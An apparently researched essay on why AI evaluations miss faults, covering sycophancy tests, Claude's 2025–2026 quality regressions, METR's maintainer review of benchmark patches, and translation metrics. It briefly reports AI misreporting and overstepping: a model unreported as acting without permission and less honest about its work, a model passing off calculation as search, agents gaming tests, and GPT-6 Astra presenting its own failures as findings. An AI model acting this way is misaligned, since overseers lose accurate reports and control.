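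Users found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI made it warmer by adding phrases such as "Good question". OpenAI announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to a user who quoted the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. In the same thread, a user complained that "Great question!" had begun appearing in responses. Both can be true, since OpenAI did not count such phrases as flattery.

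OpenAI has since widened what it measures. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer undesired responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for emotional reliance that grade every reply in long conversations with simulated users. Such tests can catch harm that builds up over many exchanges, which a thumbs-up on a single answer may miss.

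*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader test, with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, including some on personality and tone. An LLM judge rates each reply five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, and five later models complied on 80% to 89%. With fewer than three prompts per clause on average, the test could easily miss a moderate rise in sycophancy, and Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view.

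All these tests look for known faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method meant to find unknown ones too. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and searches the results for unwanted behaviour. Its estimates of how often known faults would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In a retrospective study, the method also found a fault that nobody had been looking for: a model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, but sycophancy as common as HH's should be easily common enough to measure, if the graders recognize it.

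There is less evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise about qualitative signals. In September 2026 it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessors. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI was therefore willing to block a launch over a model's behaviour. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had also done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, so the decision didn't depend on impressions alone.

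The harder case is that of April 2025, where users like a model and the tests show nothing wrong, but the testers are still uneasy. The commercial pressure to release in that situation hasn't gone away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI has not publicly described stopping a launch because of its testers' judgement when the metrics were good. It might not announce such a decision, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

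## Complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026 that the evaluations did not reproduce

Customers complained in August 2025, and again from March 2026, that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Each time, Anthropic's evaluations at first showed nothing that explained the complaints, but the company later found three separate faults. The evaluations mostly measured the right quality, but on too few of the requests that the faults affected. At OpenAI, by contrast, testers had doubts before a release, and the company's tests missed sycophancy because none of them measured it.

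### Three server bugs in 2025

In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the first wave of complaints to the servers that run its models. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, where the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

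The other two bugs began in late August and disrupted how Claude chose words. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of candidates according to their probabilities. A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely token from the list. Whether this happened depended on circumstances unrelated to the prompt, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

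Before changing its servers, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers spot-check outputs, and tries the change on a small scale. Anthropic says it missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding benchmark usually checks only whether the finished program works. If a stray token breaks the code and Claude later repairs it, the program passes, but a user watching the session has seen the error and waited longer for the result.

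Engineers also had trouble finding the bad conversations because Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access to users' chats, especially ones that nobody has submitted as feedback. The complaints conflicted with each other because once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too. One customer could therefore get repeated bad responses while a colleague noticed no problem.

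About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a Hacker News thread about the bugs, one commenter argued that a single bad message is "basically nothing" and that the online complaints had been exaggerated. Another replied that 30% was huge and that the misrouting had affected some users much more than others. The figure is compatible with both views because it includes everyone with at least one misrouted message, whether they had one or fifty. Anthropic didn't publish the full distribution of misrouted messages per user, which would have settled the disagreement.

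### How an average hides a large local fault

Suppose the payroll assistant handles 80% of requests well, and a bug lowers this to 60% in conversations that a customer resumes after a break. If those make up 5% of requests, the overall rate becomes:

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%

A 20-point drop in resumed conversations has lowered the average by only one point, or four questions in the team's test of 400, which no one would notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 79% at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need more than 25,000 questions for each version. To detect the fall from 80% to 60%, it would need only about 80 for each, all from resumed conversations. If the stored test contains no resumed conversations, the fault won't change the score.

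The same arithmetic limits what an average score could have revealed about the routing error. When the error affected 0.8% of requests, it could have lowered the average by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request would otherwise have succeeded and instead failed. At its peak, the error affected 16% of requests. A 20-point drop in the score on those requests would have lowered the average by 3.2 points, but only around that time. Anthropic hasn't said how much worse the misrouted answers were.

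The remedy is to compute scores separately for the groups that a fault might affect. OpenAI did this after similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines. A separate analysis of user retention gave this finding some support, and the team removed the machines.

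That second piece of evidence matters because splitting the data also produces false alarms. A team that checks 40 groups at the 5% level should expect about two apparent faults even when nothing is wrong. The team also has to think of the right split, and nobody at Anthropic was likely to separate requests by server type until someone suspected the servers.

### Three product changes in 2026

The second wave of complaints concerned Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes them to three changes:

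| Change | In force | What hid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Little: tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No tests of the affected sessions; staff used different builds |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Too narrow a set of evaluations |

The faults were in Claude Code's harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and history. None of the changes altered the models or the API, which developers use to send requests to the models directly. Benchmarks run through the API would therefore have shown no decline, even though Claude Code had become worse.

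Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. The tests therefore did detect the loss in capability, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems. Anthropic misjudged how much the loss would matter. Averaging may have contributed, since a slight average loss can include a large one on the hardest tasks.

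Usage data could also have misled Anthropic about what users wanted, because people often keep a default without considering it. Most users left the setting on medium even after Anthropic made it more visible. When asked, however, users said they would rather start with high effort and lower it for simple tasks, and Anthropic switched the default back.

The bug of 26 March came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives Claude a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of that record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

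Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the fault. An automated test that runs from start to finish would not pause for an hour, so it would never reach the faulty state. An internal experiment with message queues made the fault hard for staff to reproduce, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

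The length limit was a system prompt instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final reply. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each contributed, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

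A drop in one evaluation out of many could be noise, but that is less likely when it appears in both models. The line was easy to remove, so there was little reason to wait for stronger evidence. Anthropic says the limit was harmful in combination with other prompt changes. A team in this position should therefore also try removing related lines together, because if two lines both demand brevity, deleting only one may show no effect.

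### Separating a decline from the usual complaints

Some users complain after almost every release, which makes it harder to conclude that Anthropic should have believed its users sooner. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) wrote in July 2026 that Claude had been misreading his intent more than ever. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected complaints from the two days after Anthropic released new models that September. The blog exists to document AI's failings, so its selection provides little evidence of how common such opinions were. It also acknowledges that other users defended the models.

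In both of its accounts, Anthropic says that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A fault that affects few users is diluted in complaint totals, as it is in test scores. If a tool has 100,000 users and 1% of them complain in an ordinary week, it receives 1,000 complaints. A fault that triples the complaint rate among 5,000 of those users raises their weekly complaints from 50 to 150 and the total to 1,100, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary busy week. But if only 20 people a week normally complain that the tool forgets what it is doing, and the extra 100 complaints are all about that, complaints about forgetting rise sixfold, from 20 to 120.

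A complaint is much more useful if it names a symptom. One verdict that The AI Downside collected, "absolutely horrendous", is as hard to act on as the payroll reviewer's "evasive". Another complaint, which anyone can check, was that Claude ran a set of tests, searched the output for the word "PASS", and overlooked the tests that had failed.

Persistent complaints also helped, as Anthropic opened its 2025 investigation when reports became more frequent and more sustained in late August. By then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were widely sharing examples of bad output. Many also speculated that Anthropic was throttling its models, which the company denied. Users can correctly notice a decline but misjudge its cause, so a wrong explanation is no reason to dismiss their reports.

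The most valuable complaints included examples that engineers could reproduce. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log for the server bugs, says that detailed community reports helped to isolate them. In 2026 Anthropic again thanked people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples, and said they had made the fixes possible.

Some users measured the decline themselves. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had become more likely to start editing without researching the problem first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but that the symptoms she reported closely match the faults Anthropic described.

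### Declines with no known cause

In August 2024, users had also complained that Claude was becoming less helpful. Anthropic replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread issue and that the company had not changed the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the system serving it. Simon Willison posted the statement on his blog and, in a discussion of it with Clifford Adams, called the belief that models get weaker a superstition. Adams guessed that people are dazzled by a new model at first and grow more critical of its flaws with time.

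That guess is plausible and would explain why complaints persist, so persistence alone can't prove a fault. But nobody in the exchange tested it. A team could test it by saving a model's answers at launch, generating new answers to the same prompts months later, and asking users to compare them without knowing which are old. If users prefer the old answers only when they know the dates, the decline they perceive comes from their expectations. Willison reached a different verdict on the later complaints, writing in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that they were "grounded in real problems".

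The Codex investigation of October 2025 comes closest to a thorough search that found no main cause. Although neither staff use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem, OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. They found several small faults, including a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

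They also found that users' habits had changed, with more sessions over time using compaction, in which Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary and continues from there. Tibo reports that performance fell with each compaction. A user could therefore get worse results from an unchanged model, and a benchmark made of short sessions would not reveal this.

Even this search missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes a security feature that prevented some programs from finding the fast mathematical libraries they needed. His test calculation took about eleven times as long as it should have. OpenAI merged a fix the day after he posted a reproduction in January 2026. The fault affected speed in certain setups, and it shipped on 1 October, so it can't explain complaints from September. But it is a good reason not to take "no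 cause found" to mean that there was no cause.

Automatic monitoring can detect changes in a model without relying on anyone's impression. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token from a model and checks whether the probabilities have shifted. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints (models as offered by particular providers), the method flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. The other 85% showed none, so a model can go months without a detectable change while people complain about it. The method doesn't show whether a change made answers better or worse, and it would have missed all three faults of 2026, which lay outside the API.

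Running a benchmark on the finished product covers that gap. In the Hacker News post *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123 pointed to an outside tracker of Claude Code that had recorded a statistically significant drop of about 4% in a month. Such a tracker could detect a bad system prompt, but it would miss a fault that appears only after an hour's pause unless its tasks include such a pause.

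### What Anthropic changed

After the server bugs, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken systems more reliably, and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that the company was relying on more evaluations and seemed to lack unit tests, which check a small piece of code on its own. His objection was reasonable for the compiler bug, because a test can compare the fast method of choosing tokens with an exact one on the same probabilities. This avoids dilution, since Claude has no chance to recover from the error. Anthropic replaced the fast method with an exact one.

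These measures didn't prevent the faults of 2026, which arose in a different part of the product. Anthropic then promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make Claude less capable.

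The gradual rollout could help most with background complaints, if Anthropic chooses the first users at random. Users with and without the change would then complain about price, outages and unmet expectations at similar rates, so a difference in complaints between the groups would suggest that the change caused it. The comparison also needs enough users in the situation the change affects, and someone has to sort their complaints by symptom.

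## Code that passes its tests and is refused by maintainers

Anthropic's evaluations missed faults partly because they covered too few of the affected requests. With programming benchmarks, researchers can rule out that explanation by having experts review the same outputs that the benchmark tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known of these benchmarks. It asked maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes go into the code, to review patches by AI agents. The maintainers would have refused about half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

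The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. The newest model in their study came out in September 2025, so their percentages are for much weaker models than programmers use now.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that a human developer once resolved.

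1. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the project from before the developer's fix. It sees neither the fix nor the tests that came with it.
2. The agent edits the code, and its edits form the patch.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests: those that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, and existing ones that should still pass.
4. If every test passes, the patch counts as a success. A model's score is the share of tasks on which it succeeds.

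Tests score a patch without anyone reading its code. Suppose payroll software miscalculates overtime on shifts that run past midnight, and the developer's test covers one eight-hour night shift. One agent copies the whole overtime calculation into a second function for night shifts. The test passes, but whoever next changes the overtime rules will have to remember to update both copies. Another agent's patch also passes, but it still miscalculates overtime on twelve-hour shifts, which the test doesn't cover. A maintainer should refuse both patches, although only the second leaves part of the bug in place.

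### The maintainers' reviews

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged into their code.

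The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would. They knew that some patches came from humans, but METR didn't tell them which. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR told them to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include new tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

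In its main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as refused. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. This supports the assumption, but METR hadn't picked the patches at random, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

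The maintainers' acceptance rate, adjusted for noise in their decisions, averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score. The standard error was 2.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. METR had earlier found that AI tools slowed experienced developers in early 2025, and it thinks the gap makes that finding slightly less surprising.

The maintainers refused patches mainly because the code was poor, it broke something else, or it didn't fix the issue. The tests never measured style or adherence to a project's conventions, so a poorly written patch can deserve its pass and still be unfit to merge. But when a patch passes without fixing the issue, the score is wrong even about what the benchmark is meant to measure. According to The Decoder, "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals were of this kind, so adding a style check would close only part of the gap between scores and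 maintainers' judgement.

Maintainers' reasons for refusing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Opus 4's acceptance rate was little higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, although many of its failures were less serious because the patch now passed the tests and only the code quality was bad. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in that respect. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing patches, 61 and 63, so a team choosing between them by benchmark score would have missed the difference in code quality.

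### Adjusting for the refusal of human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Without this baseline, a reader would have blamed the agents for every refusal. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, then:

adjusted rate = 34% / 68% = 50%

The division does not change the benchmark scores, because all the human patches pass the tests. Averaged over the five models, the gap between the benchmark score and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points before the division and 24.2 after it. From these two figures, one can infer that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the division.

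Dividing would be exactly right if maintainers refused 32% of good patches by mistake, whoever wrote them, and never accepted a bad one. They probably do accept some bad ones. Of every 100 AI patches that passed the tests, they accepted about 39, and dividing by 0.68 suggests that 57 were good. If maintainers also accept one bad patch in ten, the share of good patches, g, is lower:

0.39 = 0.68 × g + 0.10 × (1 − g), so g = 0.50

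The division may also correct too little. Inconsistent reviewers are most likely to disagree about borderline patches. The human patches had already been reviewed and revised, so probably few of them were borderline, but more of the acceptable AI patches may have been. In that case maintainers would refuse good AI patches more than 32% of the time. Maintainers may also have recognized some human patches from their own projects and accepted them more readily, which would make the baseline too high.

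It is also unclear how many refusals of human patches were mistakes, since a project's standards may have risen after it merged them. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. At least half of the human patches they refused were therefore near misses. Treating 80% of the way as good enough gives a comparison that depends less on the final details:

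| Standard | Human patches that met it | Gap before division | Gap after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer would merge the patch | 68% | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Patch is at least 80% of the way there | about 85% | 23.8 points | about 18 points |

The 18 points are calculated from the other figures. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted gap for merging would be 16 to 30 points.

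So the gap is real, but its size is much less certain than the precise figure of 24.2 makes it look. The unadjusted figure is better for estimating how many AI patches a maintainer could merge as they stand, while the adjusted figure, despite its faults, is better for comparing AI patches with merged human ones.

### What the study could not settle

The agents had one attempt at each task and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. The maintainers also reviewed the code without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every proposed change, because METR couldn't keep the checks active on old versions of the projects.

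The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the pytest figure may reflect that person's standards as much as the patches.

METR also found that acceptance rose more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this result is too weak to establish whether the gap was widening. Its standard error is 5.5 points, and counting only models that were state of the art at release shrinks the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

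### Tests that reject sound patches

Tests can also be too strict, as many are in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI considered badly designed and contaminated (models had probably seen some of the material in training). The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in 2026 and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

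An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected each task's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times independently before a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis.

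The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Most of the faults were of four types:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the instructions don't mention, such as a particular name for a function.
- Underspecified instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.
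- Misleading instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more likely to find several faults in one task. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. This may be because the agents studied how models failed. A failed attempt can reveal that a test is too strict, but when an incomplete patch passes, there is no failure to study.

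OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. It could also be lower if the engineers were more likely to find faults in tasks they knew were suspect. Including a random sample of unflagged tasks in the reviews would have helped to measure both errors. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because a model's failure on a broken task can be blamed on the task.

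Models can pass broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of its patches may have been incomplete but still passed because the tests were lax. For other tasks, the model may have guessed a detail the task left unstated or remembered it from training.

Lax and strict tests can therefore offset each other. Suppose a model writes a sound patch for 60 of 100 tasks, strict tests reject 12 of these, and lax tests pass 12 unsound ones. The score is 60%, which matches the true rate even though the tests give the wrong result on 24 tasks. If someone repairs only the strict tests, the score rises to 72% and becomes less accurate. Teams tend to investigate failures because they look like something to fix, but an audit should sample passes too.

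Faulty benchmarks are probably common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research organization Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed. It could not judge the other four because too little information about them had been published.

### Later models under human review

Models have improved a lot since METR's March study. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026 they estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. The March study had estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes by the benchmark's tests but only 8 minutes by the maintainers'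 decisions. Both figures are rough because the study's tasks don't vary much in length.

Becker, who co-wrote the March study, argued that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model's horizon grows from 8 to 50 minutes in nine or ten months. That is a good reason not to treat the maintainers' refusals as a lasting limit on AI. But test scores rise over the same period, so a buyer who reads the latest score will still overestimate the latest model unless acceptance improves faster than the score.

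Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Maintainers set blocking criteria, which a patch must meet to be merged, and further criteria with weights. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and any other gets the weighted total. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro. That figure doesn't measure how often the criteria reject good patches.

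In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores aren't acceptance rates. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have cleared every blocking criterion, since no solution can score more than 100%, and the true share is probably higher. The two models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and lower standards. The results can't be compared directly with METR's, because FrontierCode's tasks are harder and a fixed procedure, rather than a maintainer, applies its criteria.

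Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. An average over rubric items doesn't show how much a single mistake like this matters.

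The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two newer models also fell short of the employee standard, although they led Epoch's general index of capabilities. The test is biased towards this result. Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try, and it now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes the tasks that models have mastered, models will keep failing those that remain. Keeping mastered tasks in the test and reporting their number would show progress more fairly.

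METR's November update also included work that no automatic test can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Results also differ within programming. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

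De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the patches sent to his terminal library involve AI. He says the early AI fixes weren't worth merging. They have become roughly right over the past year, but he finds that many agents still take the shortest path to a passing test. He is only one maintainer, though his complaint matches what METR's reviewers found in older models.

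Acceptance by a maintainer doesn't guarantee sound code either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged patches by agents and 5,044 by humans in the same projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' patches. If 10% of the human patches needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. Code quality may not explain the whole difference, because agents and humans may have worked on different kinds of task.

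Maintainers also consider more than the code when they decide what to merge. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who wanted a reason for the change that fits the project, a contributor who responds to questions, and someone to take responsibility for the code afterwards. METR's blind review left out these factors. The same patches might be accepted more often if a competent person answered for them, and less often if nobody did.

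METR warned in March that the standard may change as AI takes over some of the reviewing. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve some changes from its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). A rising merge rate could then reflect better patches or more lenient review. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving each new round of reviewers the same old human patches along with the new AI ones. If acceptance of the human patches climbed well above 68%, more lenient review would explain at least part of the rise.

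## Machine translation: replacing first the metric and then the human ratings

METR used maintainers' decisions to check a benchmark, then had to allow for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Machine translation researchers have gone through the same sequence over more than twenty years. They first found that their standard metric, BLEU, misranked some translation systems. They later found that the human ratings they used to judge metrics were also faulty, and they have since revised both.

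### How BLEU scores a translation

Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002. It compares a machine translation with a person's translation of the same text, called the reference, by counting the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the two share.

1. For each n from 1 to 4, find the precision pₙ, the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts no more often than the reference contains it, so repeating "the" gains nothing.
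2. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP. If the machine's translation has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. Without the penalty, a system could score well by translating only the words it was sure of.

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference translation for a payroll notice is "You must submit the form before the end of March". Both translations below are at least as long, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 for both.

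| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must submit the form after the end of March | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 0.66 |
| The form has to be in before the end of March | 7/11 | 5/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 0.40 |

The first translation would make customers miss the deadline, yet it gets a much higher BLEU score. BLEU penalizes "after" no more than any other wrong word, and it also penalizes the second translation for wording that the reference translator happened not to use.

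Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, where accidents of this kind partly cancel out, unless one system paraphrases more than another. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gave two examples. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped edit its output, so it was fluent but worded differently from the references. In the other, BLEU greatly underrated a system built on hand-written rules compared with statistical systems.

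Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and that researchers may have abandoned good ideas because BLEU didn't rise. Their examples cast the most doubt on BLEU comparisons between systems of different kinds. Two versions of one system tend to paraphrase about equally often, so BLEU is more reliable for comparing them.

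### The parity claim of 2018

Callison-Burch and colleagues took human judgement as the standard, but that standard also failed once translations became good enough. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese–English news. Bilingual crowd workers had given each translation a single score for quality, a method called direct assessment, and their scores showed no significant difference between the system and the professionals. This could mean that the translations were equally good or that the raters failed to detect a difference.

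Two teams re-tested the claim the same year. Läubli and colleagues had professional translators choose between the human and machine versions of single sentences and of whole documents. Their preference for the human version was stronger when they judged whole documents. Toral and colleagues found that professionals agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations. Some of the Chinese source texts had been translated from English, which may make them easier to translate back. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations still ranked higher.

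*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines three choices in designing such a test: who rates, how much context they see, and how the reference translations were made. It notes that the studies supporting crowd ratings used older, weaker systems. Context matters because some errors are visible only across sentences. If a translation uses "payslip" in one sentence and "salary note" in the next, each sentence is acceptable alone, but a reader of the whole document may think they are two different forms. More crowd ratings of single sentences would not have corrected the resulting bias towards the machine, because the raters never saw such errors.

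### Marking errors instead of giving a grade

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) bases a translation's score on a list of errors rather than an overall impression. A professional translator reads the document, marks each stretch of text that contains an error, and gives the error a category and a severity. A formula then converts the marks into a score. The weights can depend on the category, but are usually −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025).

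Suppose the payroll notice has a second sentence, "We do not accept late forms." Translation A is "You must submit the form after the end of March. We not accept late forms." Translation B is "The form has to be in before the end of March. We bin late forms."

| Translation | Marked words | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | after | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | −5 |
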